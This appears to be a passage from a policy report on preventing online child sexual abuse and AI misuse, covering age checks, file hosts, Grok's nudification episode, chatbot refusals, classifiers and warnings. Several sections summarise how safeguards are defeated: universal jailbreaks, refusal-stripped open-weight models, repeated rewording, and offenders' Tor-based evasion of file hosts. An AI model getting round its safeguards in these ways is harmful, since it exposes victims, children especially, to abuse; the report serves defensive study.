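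Ofcom has much better evidence on what children did. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. Over four weeks, 8 per cent visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Almost two thirds of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that the child met a barrier and left.

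The other half reached at least one site without a check and most likely saw pornography. Children in the study visited 257 pornography sites, and 47 per cent of these had accessible content. One 14-year-old boy searched for "video for age verification", then spent an evening going through 21 sites, mostly for less than a minute each, and returning to Google in between.

Another 14-year-old visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes, in an earlier round of tracking. In the later round he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site with no age check. Of the five children who visited pornography sites in both rounds, four visited more sites in the second. This is consistent with displacement, but five children are too few to establish a trend, and they were also older by the second round.

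Ofcom advises against comparing the full samples between rounds because it changed its methods, so nobody can tell from this study how many children would have visited pornography sites without the checks. The tracking was also weakened because the children knew about it and because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched the tracker off. Ofcom set aside one child who had spent almost 16 hours on pornography sites in a month, more than all the other children combined. Including that child raises the average time per visitor from 26 minutes to 68.

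Where a site placed its age check may also matter. Children spent a total of 11 hours 41 minutes on sites that showed clear, non-pornographic images before asking for proof of age, compared with 5 hours 39 minutes on sites that showed nothing before the check. Ofcom thinks the children were browsing because they expected to get further. The sites differed in other ways, so placement may not explain the whole gap, but it is probably safer to put the check before any tempting content.

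Ofcom seems about right in concluding that age checks work on individual pornography services but not yet across the system, because users move to sites without them. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had checks and another ten blocked British visitors, but there are around 20,000 pornography sites in all. Many sites lost a lot of traffic after introducing checks, while some sites without checks gained traffic.

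Falling traffic is weak evidence that age checks protect children. *Troubling 2025 Year-End Reports from the Sexual Exploitation Industry*, a summary by the campaign group Street Grace, describes a study of 19 American states with age-check laws. The study found that searches for the dominant sites that complied fell by 46.6 per cent, but many of the people who stopped searching will have been adults who did not want to show identification.

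The results are poorer elsewhere. About one in ten British 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services with age checks in December 2025. On social media, the proportion of children who came across harmful content had not changed. Only 5 per cent of children told Ofcom that they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have admitted it. ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026) summarises research in which families widely regarded age checks as easy to bypass.

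All of this concerns what children see. Services could also use age checks to help prevent abuse, by identifying adults' accounts and keeping them away from children. Ofcom has proposed requiring some services to do this, but there seems to be no evidence yet on how many approaches by adults to children it would prevent.

### File hosts

A file host stores a user's file and provides a link that anyone who has it can use to download the file. One link posted on a forum can therefore reach a very large audience. Barker and colleagues cite a study of one dark web forum in which 94 per cent of members, or nearly 91,000 people, had tried to download abuse material through a shared link.

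Between 2018 and 2020, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, where Barker and her colleagues work, detected 5.4 million abuse images across more than 760 online services. Nearly half were on one file host run by the French telecoms company Free. Users could upload very large files without an account, hide their location and protect the files with a password. After the centre published its findings in 2021, Free deleted the files the centre had reported and limited uploads to its own internet customers. A Forbes journalist judged that this had made the service useless to offenders.

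It probably had, for that one service. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the material turned up elsewhere, and offenders had plenty of alternatives. Barker and colleagues examined 93 other hosts that had held abuse material. They could upload a harmless test picture through Tor to 68 per cent of them in all three attempts. Although 59 per cent required an account, the researchers could open every one for free without identifying themselves. Such a requirement adds a minute's work and very little risk for an offender.

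The forums sorted hosts into preferred, not preferred and banned. Members preferred hosts that were fast, kept files for at least one to three months, and accepted large files and bundles of compressed files. They disliked hosts with short storage times or repeated checks that the user was human, but used them when nothing better was available. The forums banned hosts that demanded payment or reliably blocked Tor, because either could reveal members' identities, and hosts that deleted files within hours or a couple of days, because members would have had to keep re-uploading them.

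So these offenders tolerated a lot of extra effort but very little extra risk of being identified. This finding is useful for product designers, but it comes from an unusually committed group, some of whom had even built tools to get round the barriers. The people behind the blocked page requests and the men interviewed about grooming seem to have been far less careful, and ordinary inconvenience might put off more of them.

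Barker and colleagues recommend that hosts check uploads against known images, restrict anonymous uploads, and give unverified users less storage for a shorter time. These suggestions are reasonable, but the study cannot show that they would reduce abuse, because it included only hosts that had held abuse material, 93 in all. If two thirds of hosts without such material also accept uploads through Tor, that feature does little to explain why the others ended up with it.

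Ofcom, the British regulator, has pursued individual hosts. By April 2026, two had adopted perceptual matching after Ofcom raised concerns, four had cut off British users, and two more had gone offline. Ofcom also learned that two of the services it was investigating were redirecting their users to another host, which then adopted perceptual matching as well. This displacement was unusually easy to see and follow up because the services themselves were moving the users. Ofcom gives no figures on how much abuse material the changes kept from circulating.

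### What people searching for abuse material report

Protect Children carried out the largest survey of offenders for Ofcom between June 2025 and January 2026. The questionnaire appeared when someone searched for CSAM on Ahmia, a dark web search engine, and was available in 24 languages (Protect Children, *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, 2026). It drew 20,592 usable responses from adults who said they had searched for or viewed such material.

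Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that many respondents avoided platforms with age checks or strict sign-up requirements and chose ones where they could stay anonymous. This matches the forum posts and suggests that an age check may deter some adult offenders even though they would pass it, because it connects them to a face or a document. Offenders who avoid one platform may still offend elsewhere. Respondents favoured the open web (61 per cent) almost as often as the dark web (63 per cent) for their searches.

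A third of respondents said that CSAM had become harder to find, mentioning site closures, moderation, policing and paywalls, but 44 per cent had noticed no change and 23 per cent thought it had become easier. Platforms had banned or otherwise sanctioned 19 per cent of respondents, who were evidently still searching when they came across the survey, so the number of banned accounts is not a good measure of how many people have been stopped.

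However, the survey misses anyone who has already stopped, as do the interviews with arrested men about warnings. It is therefore better at showing which obstacles offenders dislike than how many people those obstacles stop, and it does not show that bans are useless.

The answers are also impossible to verify, and people may have joked, exaggerated, or misled researchers about what would hinder them. Soloveva notes in *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* that the sample contains only people who reported answering honestly, but a dishonest person could report that too. The 20,000 responses reduce random error but don't fix any of these problems. The agreement with the forum posts is more reassuring, since the people on the forums were advising each other and not talking to researchers.

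Ten per cent of respondents said they had created AI-generated CSAM, and those who described how they did it reported few obstacles. Some had used several tools, and one had clicked on the first search result. Mainstream companies' safeguards can do little to stop people from using other generators that have no safeguards.

### Which measures a chatbot could use

Image matching applies most directly to chatbots. A chatbot that accepts photographs can compare each upload with the database of known abuse images, as a file host does, and block any match so that nobody can use the chatbot to alter it. Matching would not stop a pupil from uploading a classmate's yearbook picture to alter it, because no database lists ordinary photographs as abusive. A chatbot that searches the web could also leave blocked addresses out of its results.

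Age checks work on a single user, so a chatbot company can use them too. They could keep children away from sexual conversations and from tools that edit pictures of people, which could help prevent nudification at school. An adult who wants to misuse the product will pass the check, but the survey and the forum posts suggest that he may go elsewhere if it also ties his account to his identity.

The findings on file hosts apply to any chatbot that stores images or lets users share them through a link. Its makers have to decide what someone without a traceable account can upload, how long the images stay available and who can open them. The findings are less relevant to a chatbot that neither stores nor shares images, apart from the general point about anonymity.

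Limits on messages from strangers have no real equivalent in a one-to-one chatbot, because no other users can contact the child. Starting young users on the safest settings does carry over, and the LSE researchers found some protection of this kind on AI chatbots. If a company adds group chats, public profiles or a gallery where users can comment on each other's pictures, strangers can reach children through its product too, so it will need contact limits that work.

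## Which product features make abuse take more effort?

An AI company makes the tool that produces content, while a social network or file host mostly handles photographs and messages that people made elsewhere. The AI company can therefore make abuse harder in ways those services cannot. It can train a model to be bad at a harmful task, leave out a feature an offender needs, or train the model to refuse. It can also screen requests and answers with separate software, cap how much one account can do, and limit risky capabilities to people whose identity it has verified. Getting past these obstacles may take anything from rewording a sentence to retraining a model.

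### Leaving material out of the training data

A model gets its abilities from the text and images its developer trains it on. If the developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training, the model should be of little help with that subject, however a user words the request. Training the model to refuse is a weaker safeguard in principle, because the model keeps the ability.

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained several language models from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The paper then tried to teach the models the missing subject, as a determined user of an open-weight model might. Safeguards added after training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of such retraining, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, also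 titled *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the models kept most of their general performance even though the filter also removed a good deal of harmless text.

To recover the ability, an offender needs a copy of the model's parameters, a large collection of the missing material, and the skill and computing power to retrain the model on it. Few people who want to humiliate a classmate will go that far, but a skilled person might. The protection also may not last in every kind of model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested filtering in open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on new material).

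Filtering training data suits dangerous knowledge that is specialised, but most fraud requires no specialised knowledge. A romance scam depends on affectionate, believable prose, and a developer could not remove such prose from the data without ruining the chatbot for everyone else.

Sexual images are an intermediate case. An image model can combine things it learned separately, so removing CSAM from its training data is not enough if the data still include both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Removing all nudity should make the model worse at nudifying anyone, but also somewhat less useful to artists and medical illustrators. The biology results suggest that filtering can work, but they do not show how well it would work for images.

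### Leaving out or narrowing a feature

A chatbot without photo editing can't be used to turn someone's yearbook picture into a nude image. A company that does offer photo editing can limit it, for instance by letting users change a picture's background or lighting but not undress the person in it. Someone who wants a nude image then has to find another product.

Leaving out a feature avoids the need to judge users' intentions. Narrowing a feature still requires some judgement, because software has to detect whether a picture shows a real person and whether the result is sexual. It will misclassify some swimwear, sports photographs and realistic drawings. Narrowing can also fail when the company blocks an edit in one part of the product but forgets that the same model is available through another.

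### Grok's image editing in the winter of 2025–26

The closest thing to an experiment on limiting a feature took place on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. It could remove their clothes, put them in bikinis and change their poses, according to an Independent article on Newswav. The Decoder dates the surge in sexualised images to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

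X then restricted the feature twice. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January its safety team announced that it had blocked "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this block also applied to paying users. In the same announcement, quoted by DW, X said it would also stop users from generating such images of real people in places where the images are illegal. The announcement's wording covers only Grok on X, although xAI also offers the chatbot through a separate app and website.

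Two estimates cover the days before the first restriction. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts in nine days, or at least 41 per cent of those it reviewed, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and counted 12,995 as sexualised. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days, the sample implies about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

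The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample. If CCDH drew the sample at random, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The total of three million images needs more caution. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who had edited pictures of themselves.

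Even so, the surge is good evidence that ease matters. Other tools had been able to undress people in photographs since 2019, and most X users could have found one in a few minutes. Yet The New York Times found that within days Grok's output exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. That comparison somewhat understates the use of other tools, because Grok posted its results on X automatically, whereas someone using a private app may share nothing. But millions of images in under two weeks are hard to explain if everyone who wanted to make them was already doing so elsewhere.

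Besides making the act easier, the launch showed users a famous man joking with the feature and then what other people had asked it to do. Wortley would have seen both as situations that prompt people to want to offend, and Cornish and Clarke's list includes discouraging imitation. The counts do not distinguish people who had long wanted such pictures from those who got the idea from their feed.

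The effect of the restrictions is much less clear. *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a second-hand account of the newspaper's findings, reports that the increase slowed but did not stop after X limited the feature to subscribers. This is consistent with payment putting off people who were only mildly interested. However, the novelty may have been wearing off by then, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, which could have frightened some users.

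X could probably determine from its own records whether the first restriction caused the slowdown. That restriction changed nothing for existing subscribers, so they are a natural comparison group. If they also began making fewer sexualised images after 9 January, something other than the restriction caused part of the slowdown.

Payment affects the risk of being identified as well as effort. DW reports that xAI meant the limit to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool, and the dark web forums did ban file hosts that demanded payment. But many Grok users had made their requests in public, from their own accounts, and were presumably less worried about being identified. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". They had a point, since victims are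 no better off when the abuser has paid to use the tool.

The block of 14 January was the better measure in principle because it targeted the abusive act, regardless of who requested it. However, it was slow to take effect. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still digitally undress people in pictures. There seems to be no published count of images for the following weeks, so it is unclear how much the block reduced abuse once it worked.

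Neither restriction could remove the images that Grok had already made. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that pictures stayed available at their direct URLs even after X had removed the posts. eSafety advises companies to build safety into their operations from the outset, and what happened with Grok over eleven days is a fairly strong reason to do so.

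### Trained refusals

Most chatbots have to handle some subjects that can be misused, so developers train models to decline harmful requests, using examples of what to refuse and what to answer. A refusal is a minor obstacle for a casual user, but it ends the attempt unless the user rewords the request or goes elsewhere.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), all from AISI, tested how much help offenders can get from AI. They worked with police and policy experts on three offences: romance scams, identity theft, and frauds in which the offender impersonates a company's chief executive. They wrote what amounts to a crime script for each offence, dividing it into six stages, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more people.

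For each stage the researchers wrote an opening question and a follow-up, making a conversation of 12 prompts. They varied the offence, the supposed offender's technical skill and how they framed the purpose of the questions, and put the conversations to 14 language models in a range of settings. That produced 20,088 evaluations, each run five times. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers on two six-point scales, one for whether an answer gave the offender something he could use and the other for whether it gave him more than a web search would.

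Most answers were of little use to a fraudster. On the first scale, 88.5 per cent were refusals or generic information, and 5.6 per cent contained material ready for immediate use. Models provided information more readily, but 67.5 per cent of answers still offered no more than the experts would expect from a basic search. Models gave more help when the criminal purpose was disguised than when it was open, by an average of 0.86 points on the first scale, but that help was still rarely ready to use.

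Refusals were firmest for technical requests. When the questions were openly criminal, responses about identity theft averaged 1.17, where 1 is an outright refusal, compared with 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for impersonating an executive. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate and harmful help are harder to tell apart in social manipulation. Almost anyone could ask how to sound trustworthy, whereas asking how to break into an account sounds suspicious in itself.

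Two of the 14 were open-weight models retrained to remove their refusals, and 22.5 per cent of their answers were ready to use. The overall figure of 5.6 per cent includes these two. If every model setting supplied the same number of answers, the rate for the guarded models alone was about 4.4 per cent, a fifth of the rate for the retrained models. The retrained models' answers sometimes included ethical advice alongside the harmful material. For example, one answer supplied fake dating profiles for a planned romance scam and included advice to be "authentic and honest".

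The stripped models were more compliant, but their answers were not much more informative. Only 10.7 per cent of those answers gave detailed guidance beyond what a search would easily find, compared with 7.5 per cent for all models, and a guarded model from the French company Mistral scored higher on this measure than either stripped model. Neither stripped model appears in the study in its original form, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the models. Refusals probably still account for most of the gap, since the smaller stripped model has only eight billion parameters and was compared with some of the most capable systems of 2025.

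These results make the safeguards look stronger than they are in one respect, because the researchers fixed all the prompts in advance and so could not respond to a refusal as a persistent offender would. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that skilled attackers would probably get more from the models. The study also covers only text, and it compares the answers with what experts expected a web search to find, not with an actual search. It measures the information a model provides, but a romance scammer with thirty targets may mainly want help writing the messages.

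OpenAI reports that a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than its predecessor to requests to commit fraud when acting as an agent, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests overall. OpenAI ran the tests itself and compared only its own models.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier gives the company a second chance to catch abuse that the model lets through. An offender then needs a request that gets past the model and an answer that does not look like abuse to the classifier. The company can update the classifier without retraining the model, and some newer classifiers use signals from inside the model as it works instead of relying on the text alone.

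Adding such layers has made some products much harder to defeat. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards with an existing public method. The second system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method.

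That improvement concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and is little evidence of progress against fraud or nudification. AISI usually found safeguards on other subjects easier to bypass, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Companies build classifiers for specific dangers, so a strong biology classifier does nothing to stop a fake dating profile. Requests with few innocent uses are also easier to block, so nudification should be easier to block than fraud.

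More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attack, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). How much a company had invested in its defences mattered more. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, also found large differences when it tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated that an attacker could break the safeguards of two models for under $300 each, but would need more than $14,000 for either of the others.

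AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, even the best-defended, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method for generating them. Seven hours of an expert's time is a serious obstacle to almost everyone, but it will be a poor measure of difficulty if software can do the work.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests or images one account can make in a given period. It has little effect on someone who wants a single fake picture of a classmate, because even a strict limit has to allow enough requests for the product to be useful to ordinary users. It matters more to a fraudster who needs hundreds of messages a day, or to anyone who has to try many times before a safeguard fails.

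A little arithmetic shows why repeated attempts are such a problem. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often two models refused test requests for forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so *p* is 0.085 for Astra and 0.41 for Sol.

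| Attempts | At least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 59% |

Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and often repeat the same mistake. These figures also leave out the classifiers and monitoring around the model. But the pattern should still hold. A model that refuses nine in ten bad requests will usually stop someone who tries once, but someone who tries all evening is likely to get through unless the product slows them down or suspends them.

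Offenders can get around a per-account rate limit by opening more accounts. The limit will do little if new accounts are as easy to create as they were on the file hosts that Barker and colleagues tested, so its effectiveness depends on how much effort sign-up takes.

### Reserving abilities for verified users

Some abilities are too useful to remove but too dangerous to give to everyone. Finding software flaws is a clear example, because the people who repair them need much the same help as those who exploit them. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cybersecurity configurations behind separate access tiers.

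An offender then has to pass the check, borrow or steal a verified account, or settle for the restricted version. This is a much higher barrier than a subscription fee. It fails if the check is careless or if a verified person is the offender, which a company cannot rule out by looking at credentials.

Verification is harder to apply to the offences most relevant to ordinary chatbots. It suits software security, where an identifiable profession has a legitimate need. But no profession needs to digitally undress people in photographs without their consent, so leaving out that ability makes more sense than reserving it for verified users. Fraud is difficult to restrict through verification because nearly every user has a legitimate need to write persuasive messages.

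A company can also restrict suspicious accounts instead of approving trustworthy ones. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This keeps the ability open to most people, but the company has to work out which accounts to suspect. eSafety warns that there is no standard profile of people who sexually exploit children, and advises platforms to look for risky behaviour instead of types of user. OpenAI also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

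### Casual and determined users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers testing models, not from observing offenders. The exception is the Grok episode, which provides clearer evidence of what happened when the barriers were missing than of what happened when X put them back. This table's judgements about casual users are therefore partly inferred from what each measure requires of them.

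| Measure | Someone acting on curiosity or impulse | Someone who will keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Holds, if the ability depends on specialised material | Mostly holds, though a skilled person may retrain an open-weight model |
| Missing or narrowed feature | Holds, if the company has closed every route to it | Holds within the product, so he has to leave |
| Trained refusal | Usually holds when the request is plainly abusive | Delays him, and fails if he can retrain the model |
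| Classifier | Usually holds for the abuse it was built to detect | Costs him anything from minutes to many hours |
| Rate limit | Barely affects someone who wants one picture | Reduces volume and repeated attempts |
| Verified access | Holds | Holds unless he can pass the check or get someone else's account |

A determined user who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can post it online, and a casual user can then copy it in a minute. A company that runs the model on its own computers can fix the weakness, so how quickly it does so matters as well as how strong its safeguards are. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Sharing is less of a problem when a product lacks the feature an abuser would need, because there is no trick to pass on.

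A company trying to prevent nudification has good reason to start by limiting what its photo editor can do, and to use refusals and classifiers to enforce those limits. Hardly anyone loses anything of value if the editor will not undress real people, and many of those who would misuse it seem to act because it is easy. Designers have weaker options against fraud, because a refusal works only when the message or the conversation around it reveals the fraud. Rate limits can at least make it harder for one person to deceive hundreds of others at once.

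## How can an AI product raise the risk of being caught and remove excuses?

A missing feature stops even a user who is certain nobody is watching. Monitoring, bans and warnings depend much more on what users believe. A user may not try to misuse a chatbot if he expects the company to notice, identify him and act. He may also give up if the product makes it hard to keep believing that what he wants is legal or harmless.

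Secret monitoring can catch abusers, but it deters nobody in advance. The cameras on the English buses reduced vandalism because children knew about them. An AI company has some reason to be less open about its monitoring, since it also worries people who mean no harm.

### Tying requests to a person

An account lets a company connect a user's requests over time and suspend that user's access. An abuser's sense of risk depends on what he had to provide to open the account. Anyone can create an email address in a minute, but a phone number, payment card or identity document may lead back to a real person. Judging by the file hosts that the dark web forums banned, committed offenders probably care more about being traced than about having to fill in a sign-up form.

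A pupil who wants to nudify a classmate may already have signed in under his own name without thinking about it. Reminding him of this when he uploads the photo would cost the company very little. The reminder might deter him, because warnings about traceable IP addresses deterred people in the honeypot trial, but that trial took place in a different setting.

Products built on another company's model need an extra step to identify individual users. OpenAI might know only which developer's product a request came from, so its *CSAM guidance* advises developers to tie every upload to a user through a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one person. OpenAI can then act against that person. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends banning offenders permanently and using device and email identifiers to recognise those who come back.

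Companies can also make the output traceable. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it attaches provenance signals to the files its tools generate so that investigators can trace a file to its origin. Runway admits that this is not a complete solution. A screenshot usually doesn't preserve the signals, and they won't deter an abuser who has never heard of them.

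### Automated and human review

Software has to do most of the monitoring because no company could employ enough people to read every conversation. At Runway, software compares uploads with databases of known abuse images, and classifiers scan for new images and for attempts to make them. Staff then review everything the software flags. In 2025, the company sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects them. That figure counts only what Runway found and confirmed, so it gives little idea of how many people tried.

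On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for abuse images that are not yet in any database, including AI-generated ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be right. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, 20 per cent of its flags would be right. The new one would flag 520 images to find roughly the same 200, so about 38 per cent of its flags would be right. The starting numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI gave only a relative estimate.

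Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. In SafetyKit's test, it detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because fal's is a share of flags, SafetyKit's is a share of abusive cases, and invideo's depends partly on its own rules for banning people.

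OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, is not a neutral judge because it worked with OpenAI on the launch. It does highlight the card's important caveat that the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between real traffic and a prepared test.

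Suppose a classifier catches 85 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set where half the images show abuse, more than 99 per cent of its flags are right. But on a service where one image in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads contain 100 abuse images. The classifier catches 85 of them and flags about 1,000 harmless images, so only one flag in 13 is right. It would be reckless to ban people or report them to the police without a person checking the flagged images first. OpenAI gives its abuse-image classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC.

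The classifier also misses abuse images of some children far more often than others. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that its main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5 and 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children at least two and a half times as often. According to ROOST, the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

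Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works at ROOST, credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should investigate the cause. Both points seem right. Other developers have not published comparable figures, so nobody can say whether their classifiers are fairer. The gap won't affect deterrence if offenders never learn about it, but each missed image is a lost chance to identify a child who needs help.

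### ChatGPT's warnings

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier and "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". These are warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find material that sexualises children. They are probably the most direct application so far of the search-engine research to a chatbot.

According to Newsroom America, a warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the user to help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

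People who had tested warnings on search pages helped OpenAI adapt them for ChatGPT. OpenAI's advisers included Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania and Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent. Scanlan led the evaluation of Pornhub's chatbot, and Ó Ciardha led the experiment on Ahmia. Both researchers also co-wrote the Google study by Umbach and colleagues, as did people from both organisations.

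| Part of the intervention | Family of techniques | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the attempt | Increase the effort | Honeypot trials, which did not separate the extra step from the message |
| State the consequences | Increase the risk; remove excuses | Randomised honeypot trials, in which fewer people tried to enter a site |
| Point to help | Remove excuses, by assisting compliance | Experiments on Ahmia and Google, which measured clicks |
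| Remove the conversation | Reduce the rewards | Inference |
| Pause access for 24 hours | Increase the effort and the risk | Inference |
| Escalate for repetition | Increase the risk | Inference |

There is therefore reasonable evidence for the wording of the warning but very little for the penalties, because the search engines in those studies did not suspend anyone. ChatGPT's intervention is more severe than those tested, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

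No results from ChatGPT appear to be public. Newsroom America reports that Ó Ciardha and Scanlan "independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages", which could mean a trial in ChatGPT or their earlier work on Ahmia. If the trial was in ChatGPT, their role as advisers makes it more important that they publish the data, so that researchers who had no part in the design can check it.

Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's partnerships with technology companies have shown people 70 million warning messages. The title describes each message as an intercepted attempt, but some people carry on after a warning, so the number of warnings doesn't measure how many attempts they stopped.

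There are still decent reasons to expect the pause to help. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The arrest described in a warning may never happen, whereas losing ChatGPT for a day happens at once and shows the user that the company noticed. The pause also lasts longer than the user's arousal, so someone who ignored the consequences at the time may think differently the next day. But anyone with a second account or another chatbot loses very little.

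The threat may also discourage users from accepting help. Ahmia's users could click on a help link anonymously. But a ChatGPT user may have given the company his name and card number, and has just read that it may report him if he does this again. He could easily suspect that the help link is a trap. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating plainly what the support service will and won't pass on, and it could test whether that increases clicks.

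It is also unclear how the pause fits with OpenAI's existing rules. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a stricter policy, under which the company immediately bans accounts that upload or request CSAM and reports the uploads and requests to NCMEC. Perhaps the pause is for people who ask where to find such material, while uploading it or trying to generate it still leads to a ban and a report. If so, OpenAI should make this distinction clear in its public explanation, because users can't be deterred by a consequence they misunderstand.

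### Answering an excuse

A chatbot can respond to the user's own words, which often contain the excuse, while a search engine shows everyone much the same notice. Someone who wants a naked picture of a classmate may write that it's only a joke, that a fake picture can't hurt anyone, or that the classmate posts bikini photos anyway. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described such reasoning as a way for people to break rules they broadly accept.

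A chatbot could respond to the particular excuse a user gives. It could tell someone who calls it a joke how victims have described finding such pictures, and tell someone who thinks it is legal that it may be a crime. For a user with scruples, this ought to work better than a general notice. But the honeypot and Ahmia trials used fixed messages, and Pornhub's chatbot had scripted answers, so these studies do not show whether a tailored reply would work better.

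A drawback of tailoring is that users can argue with a chatbot. If it replies that it can't edit a photo because the woman in it has not consented, the user will say that she has, since the explanation revealed which lie to use. AISI's fraud tests showed that a better story can work.

The chatbot can avoid some of this by giving a reason that does not depend on anything the user could claim. If it says "I don't make sexual images from photos of real people," the user has no missing fact to supply, and the chatbot can still add that such images do serious harm. This works for nudification because the rule needs no exceptions, but it works much less well for fraud, where context matters because a message asking a relative for money may be honest.

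A bare "I can't help with that" is harder to argue with, but it looks the same whether a filter has misclassified a holiday photo or the user has asked for something criminal. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and people have learned that rewording often works. An honest user will sensibly try again, and a less honest one may keep looking for wording that gets through. The refusal removes no excuse and suggests no risk of being caught. This argument is based on how people use chatbots, not on experiments.

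ChatGPT's new warnings end the discussion. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account, so the user has nobody to argue with and loses whatever he had built up over earlier messages, such as a fictional setting that was slowly becoming more explicit. These are strong reasons to use the design in clear cases, but it would be much too blunt for an ambiguous first request.

A product also has to distinguish offenders from people who need help. A child describing abuse, or a man frightened by his own thoughts, may use many of the same words as someone looking for abuse material. A search engine sees only a few words, but a chatbot can read the whole message and ask a question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, on how AI systems should respond when people disclose child sexual exploitation or abuse.

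A company could test the wording of refusals at little expense. It would randomly give users who make a plainly abusive request a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a refusal with a reason and a consequence, then count how many tried again that day and that month. The honeypot trials had a few hundred participants, and a large chatbot company could presumably reach that number quickly. The count would still miss anyone who took the request to a different product.

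### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

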